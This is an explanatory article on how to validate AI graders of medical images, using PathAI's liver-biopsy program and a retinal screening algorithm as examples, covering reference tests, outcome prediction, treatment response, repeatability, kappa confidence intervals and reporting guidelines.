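To find out whether AIM-NASH or a pathologist comes closer to the patient's true condition, researchers need evidence that does not come from clinicians grading the same image. They can use a more accurate test, follow the patients over time, check whether the AI's scores change after an effective treatment, or run a trial in which the AI's grades affect care.

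### Checking the image against a better test

Diabetic macular oedema is a good candidate for a better test than grading photographs. The swelling lies within the retina, and a flat photograph shows it mainly through indirect signs such as hard exudates, the fatty deposits left by leaking blood vessels. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to produce a cross-section of the retina, so doctors can measure its thickness. OCT could show how many of the 97 eyes that the algorithm appeared to refer wrongly in the retinal study did have swelling, and how many of the specialists' 79 cases had none.

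OCT can't show whether the swelling will damage a patient's sight. Its results can also mislead if only patients with suspected oedema have the test, because the study then misses the cases nobody suspected. To reduce costs, a study can give the better test to only some patients. The FDA accepts this design as long as those patients include a random sample of the ones on whom the two original methods agree.

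Researchers can also compare an AI's score with a test of something related. Iyer, Juyal and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* for PathAI's liver program, under its newer name, AIM-MASH. The program gives continuous scores as well as whole-number grades, with stage 3 fibrosis running from 3 to 4. The researchers used Kendall's tau, the share of patient pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

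Tau was 0.52 between the program's steatosis score and liver fat on MRI, so they ordered about 76% of pairs of patients the same way, ignoring ties. Tau was 0.33 between the fibrosis score and liver stiffness, or about 67% of pairs. The fibrosis score had no clear correlation with liver fat, which suggests that the program was not just giving sicker livers higher scores on every measure. To show that the program measures fibrosis better than pathologists do, researchers would also need the correlation between the pathologists' grades and stiffness in the same patients.

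### Does the score predict what happens to patients?

Later outcomes matter more to patients than any test result, but they take time to appear. *Predictors of fibrosis, clinical events and mortality in MASLD*, an international study of fatty liver disease, found that 2.1% of all patients and 8.3% of those with cirrhosis died within five years. Fibrosis stage was strongly associated with death and liver complications, so an AI's score should predict these outcomes at least as well as a pathologist's stage does.

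Iyer and colleagues, many of whom worked for PathAI, tested whether the continuous fibrosis score predicted progression in two completed drug trials. Patients in STELLAR-3 started with stage 3 fibrosis, and the outcome was progression to cirrhosis. Patients in STELLAR-4 already had cirrhosis, and the outcome was a liver-related complication.

| | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients | 725 | 794 |
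| Score that separated slow from rapid progression | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Patients below this score | 436 | 531 |
| Patients at or above it | 289 | 263 |
| P-value for the difference in progression | 0.00000003 | 0.03 |
| AUC of the continuous score (95% confidence interval) | 0.66 (0.60–0.71) | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| AUC of the program's whole-number stage | 0.59 (0.55–0.63) | 0.54 (0.47–0.59) |

The paper's summary describes the scores as strongly predictive, which fits the p-value for stage 3. But a p-value depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the effect, so the AUCs are a better guide to how useful the scores are. The AUC for stage 3 was 0.66, only modestly above the 0.50 expected by chance, and the lower confidence limit of the AUC for patients with cirrhosis was barely above 0.50.

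Iyer and colleagues also chose the cutoffs that best separated slow from rapid progression in these same patients. Trying many cutoffs and keeping the best one makes chance differences look significant. If the search covered the middle 80% of scores, Miller and Siegmund's 1982 correction for this would raise the p-value for stage 4 from 0.03 to about 0.3, while the result for stage 3 would remain highly significant. The correction is somewhat too severe here because the cutoffs were rounded.

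Even the stage 3 result may depend partly on pathologists' grades. If doctors diagnosed cirrhosis from a second biopsy, a patient near the boundary could appear to progress because of a small difference in grading. Complications in patients with cirrhosis depend less on biopsy grades, but the evidence for predicting them is weaker. Follow-up was also short for such a slow disease. After 20 months, only 89 of the 725 stage 3 patients and 102 of the 794 with cirrhosis remained in the analysis.

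The STELLAR trials also supplied slides for training the program. Although it was trained on pathologists' annotations and grades, not on outcomes, patients from new trials would provide a stronger test. The table compares two versions of the program's own score. It shows that the continuous score contains information that the whole-number stage loses, but not that the program predicts outcomes better than a pathologist.

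The result has apparently not been replicated in an independent group of patients. In related work on other liver programs, *Outcome prediction in metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* (2024) used images of 452 unstained biopsies to build scores that predict death and liver failure directly. *Digital quantitation of bridging fibrosis and septa reveals changes in natural history*, a study of 57 patients over 48 weeks, concludes that longer studies are needed to establish whether changes in its AI fibrosis score matter clinically.

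*Liver biopsy in the modern era*, a review, describes an AI that measured liver fat on heart scans from 5,702 people without symptoms. Over 15 years, the AI's measure was associated with cardiovascular disease, stroke and death, independently of the other factors in the analysis. Doctors could therefore get a warning from scans that patients were having anyway. But the association doesn't show that each measurement was accurate or that treating people based on the measurements would prevent deaths.

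A new score should also improve on information doctors already have. According to AJMC, a managed-care journal, each one-point rise in FIB-4, a score that combines age and routine blood results, was associated with a 14% higher rate of progression to cirrhosis among patients at stage 2 or 3. *AI-Cirrhosis-ECG (ACE) score for predicting decompensation and liver outcomes* tested whether adding an AI score based on heart tracings to an established liver score improved predictions. It did in all three groups of patients, including one from another country.

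### Does the score respond to treatment?

If a drug is known to work, a good grader should find more improvement in treated patients than in those on placebo. Errors shrink that difference. If a grader's mistakes are equally common in both groups,

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 30% of treated patients and 15% of placebo patients truly improve. A grader who recognises 60% of improvements and wrongly reports improvement in 10% of other patients would report improvement rates of 25% and 17.5%. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 7.5, so a trial could easily miss it.

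Iyer and colleagues applied AIM-MASH to biopsies from ATLAS, a trial of the drugs cilofexor and firsocostat. The table covers 62 patients who took both drugs and 37 who took a placebo.

| Improvement | AI: drugs | AI: placebo | Pathologist: drugs | Pathologist: placebo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Less fibrosis, MASH no worse | 27% | 16% | 19% | 11% |
| MASH resolved, fibrosis no worse | 24% | 14% | 5% | 0% |
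| Activity score at least 2 points lower | 60% | 24% | 35% | 11% |

The paper emphasises that the program found more improvement in treated patients than the pathologist did, and larger differences from placebo. However, the program also found more improvement in patients on placebo. The odds ratios for the drugs' effect were almost the same with either grader. For fibrosis they were 2.2 with both, and for the activity score they were 5.1 with the program and 5.7 with the pathologist. With both graders, only the difference in activity score was statistically significant. ATLAS is therefore weak evidence that the program is more sensitive to treatment.

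The continuous score did show a larger fall in fibrosis with the drugs than with placebo (p = 0.02), but only among patients whom the program had already classed as improved (17 on the drugs and six on placebo). Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not subgroups chosen by patients' results.

PathAI's *A New Path Forward* concludes that WAYFIND, a trial of combined semaglutide, cilofexor and firsocostat in patients with cirrhosis, would have succeeded if its design had included the company's AI. The combination missed the trial's main goal for fibrosis when pathologists graded the biopsies unaided, but met it when they used the AI.

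When the program did the grading, semaglutide alone and the other two drugs without it also appeared to reduce fibrosis. Unaided grading may have missed real benefits, or the program might have responded to another change in the tissue, such as a loss of fat. WAYFIND alone can't distinguish these explanations. A more convincing test would use a drug whose effect on fibrosis other evidence has already established. In any trial, researchers should choose the grader before they see the results, because using whichever one shows a benefit gives the drug two chances to succeed by luck.

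### Trials of decisions made with the AI

None of this evidence shows that patients are better off when doctors use the AI. To find out, researchers can randomly assign patients or clinics to care with or without it, then compare outcomes such as loss of sight. The comparison also reflects what happens after the grade, including whether doctors follow the AI's advice, whether patients attend their appointments and how much harm false alarms cause.

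For the same reason, such a trial is a poor test of the grades. An accurate program may bring no benefit if doctors ignore it or have no effective treatment to offer, and a mediocre one may help if it gives patients an answer on the same day.

These trials also have to be large. If 2% of people in a screening programme have moderate or worse retinopathy, then at the sensitivities measured in the retinal study, the algorithm would find 19.4 cases per 1,000 people and the ophthalmologists' majority decision would find 16.8. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A study in which both grade the same photographs would need far fewer people, so it makes sense to establish accuracy that way before running a trial.

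### Repeatability

Iyer and colleagues ran AIM-MASH ten times on each slide image, and it gave the same grade every time, for a kappa of 1. They contrast this with an earlier study in which pathologists who graded the same biopsies twice matched their own first grades 37% to 74% of the time.

The comparison makes the program look better than it is. A fixed program does the same calculations each time it opens the same file, so a kappa of 1 between its repeat readings shows only that nothing random affects its answer. A retinal program that wrongly raised every grade by one step would also have a kappa of 1 with itself.

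Scanning the same slides again is more informative, because the image file changes while the tissue stays the same. In the validation for regulators, AIM-NASH was less consistent when different laboratories scanned the slides than when one scanner scanned them on different days. Scanner differences could distort a drug trial. If a laboratory replaced its scanner between patients' first and second biopsies, and the new images led to slightly higher grades, the patients would appear to get worse.

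Preparing a new slide from the same biopsy adds another source of variation. *Effect of liver biopsy size on MASLD fibrosis assessment* notes that programs that read stained tissue have to allow for differences in staining. The needle may also miss the most damaged part of the liver. *Digital Pathology Quantification of the Continuum of Cirrhosis Severity* (Petitjean, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this using five biopsies from each of 20 cirrhotic livers. Repeatability studies should therefore state whether the researchers repeated the calculation, the scan, the slide or the biopsy.

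### What to report

A kappa is much more useful when readers also have the following information.

| What to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Full confusion matrix | Recalculate kappa, sensitivity and specificity |
| Weights and number of grades | Tell whether two kappas are comparable |
| Share of patients at each grade, and how researchers selected them | Estimate kappa and false alarms in another clinic |
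| Errors by grade and direction | See whether the AI tends to miss disease or exaggerate it |
| Clinicians' results against the same reference | Compare the AI with people fairly |
| Who made the reference grades, what they could see and how they settled disagreements | Judge which errors the AI and the reference might share |
| Confidence intervals that allow for several images per patient | Judge whether a difference could be due to chance |

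The FDA also recommends reporting results for each site and relevant patient group, along with a full count of excluded cases. Krause and colleagues, for example, excluded 145 retinal images that were not fully gradable. A clinical program might refer all such patients, which would reduce the algorithm's specificity from 92.3% to 84.7% if none of the 145 had moderate or worse disease. For unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative.

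### How uncertain is kappa in a small study?

Suppose an AI and a clinician each grade 50 images from 50 patients.

| | Clinician: diseased | Clinician: healthy | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI: diseased | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| AI: healthy | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

They agree on 44 images, so pₒ is 0.88. Chance agreement is 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.656, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65. The standard error is

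√(0.88 × 0.12 / 50) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.134

The 95% confidence interval is 0.65 ± 1.96 × 0.134, or 0.39 to 0.91. In the Landis and Koch bands, the true agreement could be anything from "fair" to "almost perfect". Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 1,370 patients.

If the 50 images instead show both eyes of 25 patients, the study contains less information. An AI that misreads one eye is more likely to misread the other, because both may have the same unusual feature. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

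design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation in grader agreement between images from the same patient. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1.5, so the 50 images provide as much information as about 33 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.5 to 0.164, and the interval widens to between 0.33 and 0.97.

Researchers usually don't know ρ, but they can use a method called the cluster bootstrap:

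1. Draw patients at random from the study, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original sample.
2. Include all of each chosen patient's images and calculate kappa.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Use the middle 95% of the kappas as the confidence interval.

Resampling images instead of patients would make the confidence interval too narrow. PathAI calculated its intervals for each fibrosis stage by resampling "cases". Some patients had biopsies from before and after treatment, so if a case means one biopsy, the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than the intervals suggest. Readers could check this if the grades for each image were published with a code for each patient, because a confusion matrix alone doesn't show which images come from the same patient.

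Even a large study can have very few patients at one grade. The panel placed only 12 of PathAI's biopsies at stage 0, so the 95% interval for assisted pathologists' positive agreement at that stage ran from 55% to 100%.

The bootstrap is also unreliable with very few patients, however many measurements each one provides. Sahu and colleagues discuss a study in which two people measured nerve tracts on brain scans of ten volunteers. The researchers scanned each volunteer three times and reconstructed each scan twice. Because standard intervals for concordance assume a large sample, Sahu and colleagues developed an alternative based on a model of the repeated measurements. In their simulations, the new intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were narrower than the standard ones.

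A confidence interval computed by resampling patients leaves out uncertainty about the clinicians. If a study compares an AI with three radiologists, the interval applies only to those three. A claim about radiologists in general requires more radiologists and an analysis that treats both patients and radiologists as samples.

### What current guidance covers

Researchers can draw on several guidelines, but none covers everything in the list above.

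| Guidance | Latest version | Main purpose | Main gap for graded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA statistical guidance | 2007 | Reporting tests with a positive or negative result | Excludes ordinal grades and several samples per patient |
| GRRAS | 2011 | Reporting studies of reliability and agreement | Not designed to assess accuracy or AI |
| CLAIM | 2024 | Reporting AI studies in medical imaging | Covers the whole study, with little detail on kappa |
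| Metrics Reloaded | 2024 | Choosing measures of performance for image analysis | Does not set out how to report a whole study |
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Reporting the diagnostic accuracy of AI | Does not specifically ask for kappa's weights |

In its 2007 guidance, which it still lists as final, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the comparison method and report positive and negative percent agreement with confidence intervals when no reference standard exists. They should also state which grader they used as the comparator, because percent agreement depends on that choice. In the retinal study, the algorithm flagged 97.1% of the images that the specialists graded as moderate or worse, but the specialists gave those grades to only 62.4% of the images that the algorithm flagged.

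GRRAS, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies, is the reporting guideline most relevant to kappa. Researchers who follow it should report how they chose the graders and patients, whether the graders worked independently and how uncertain the results are. Under CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, researchers should report who annotated the images and how they dealt with variation between annotators. Its 2024 update recommends "reference standard" over "ground truth", which can suggest the labels are free of error.

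*Metrics Reloaded* helps researchers choose a statistic based on features of the task, including whether some mistakes are worse than others. In *Metric Hub*, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) offer a similar guide to 60 measures of data quality. They argue that researchers often assume their data are good because a model performs well, which is a mistake if the test labels are wrong.

STARD-AI is the newest of these guidelines. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues consulted more than 240 people to adapt it from an older checklist for diagnostic tests (*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, 2025). Of its 40 items, 14 are new and four are revised, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows it. Under the checklist, researchers should report a table of the AI's results against the reference standard, the range of disease severity,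 and whether the people who set the reference standard could see the AI's results. They must give details of error and fairness analyses only if they carried them out, and no item specifically covers clinicians' results on the same cases.

There is still little evidence on compliance with STARD-AI. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, from a study that used sound recordings, nine entries are blank, including those for the planned sample size, error and fairness analyses, the study protocol, funding and commercial interests. Some of these entries may not have applied, and one study can't show what is typical. In broader evidence from before STARD-AI, more than a third of the lung cancer studies that Duncan and colleagues reviewed did not fully report their reference standard.

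*The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey* (Elangovan, Akbary and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 liver doctors and 13 pathologists about AI and biopsies. All 36 agreed on the need for defined standards for interpreting biopsies, data quality and expert oversight. Biopsy grading is the current reference, and 20 of the liver doctors but only eight of the pathologists called it an imperfect gold standard.

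Thirty of the 36 also agreed that AI measurements of fibrosis could serve as the comparator for developing new blood tests and scans. Any errors the AI had learned from pathologists could then carry over to those tests and scans, so an AI used this way would need particularly strong evidence from patient outcomes.
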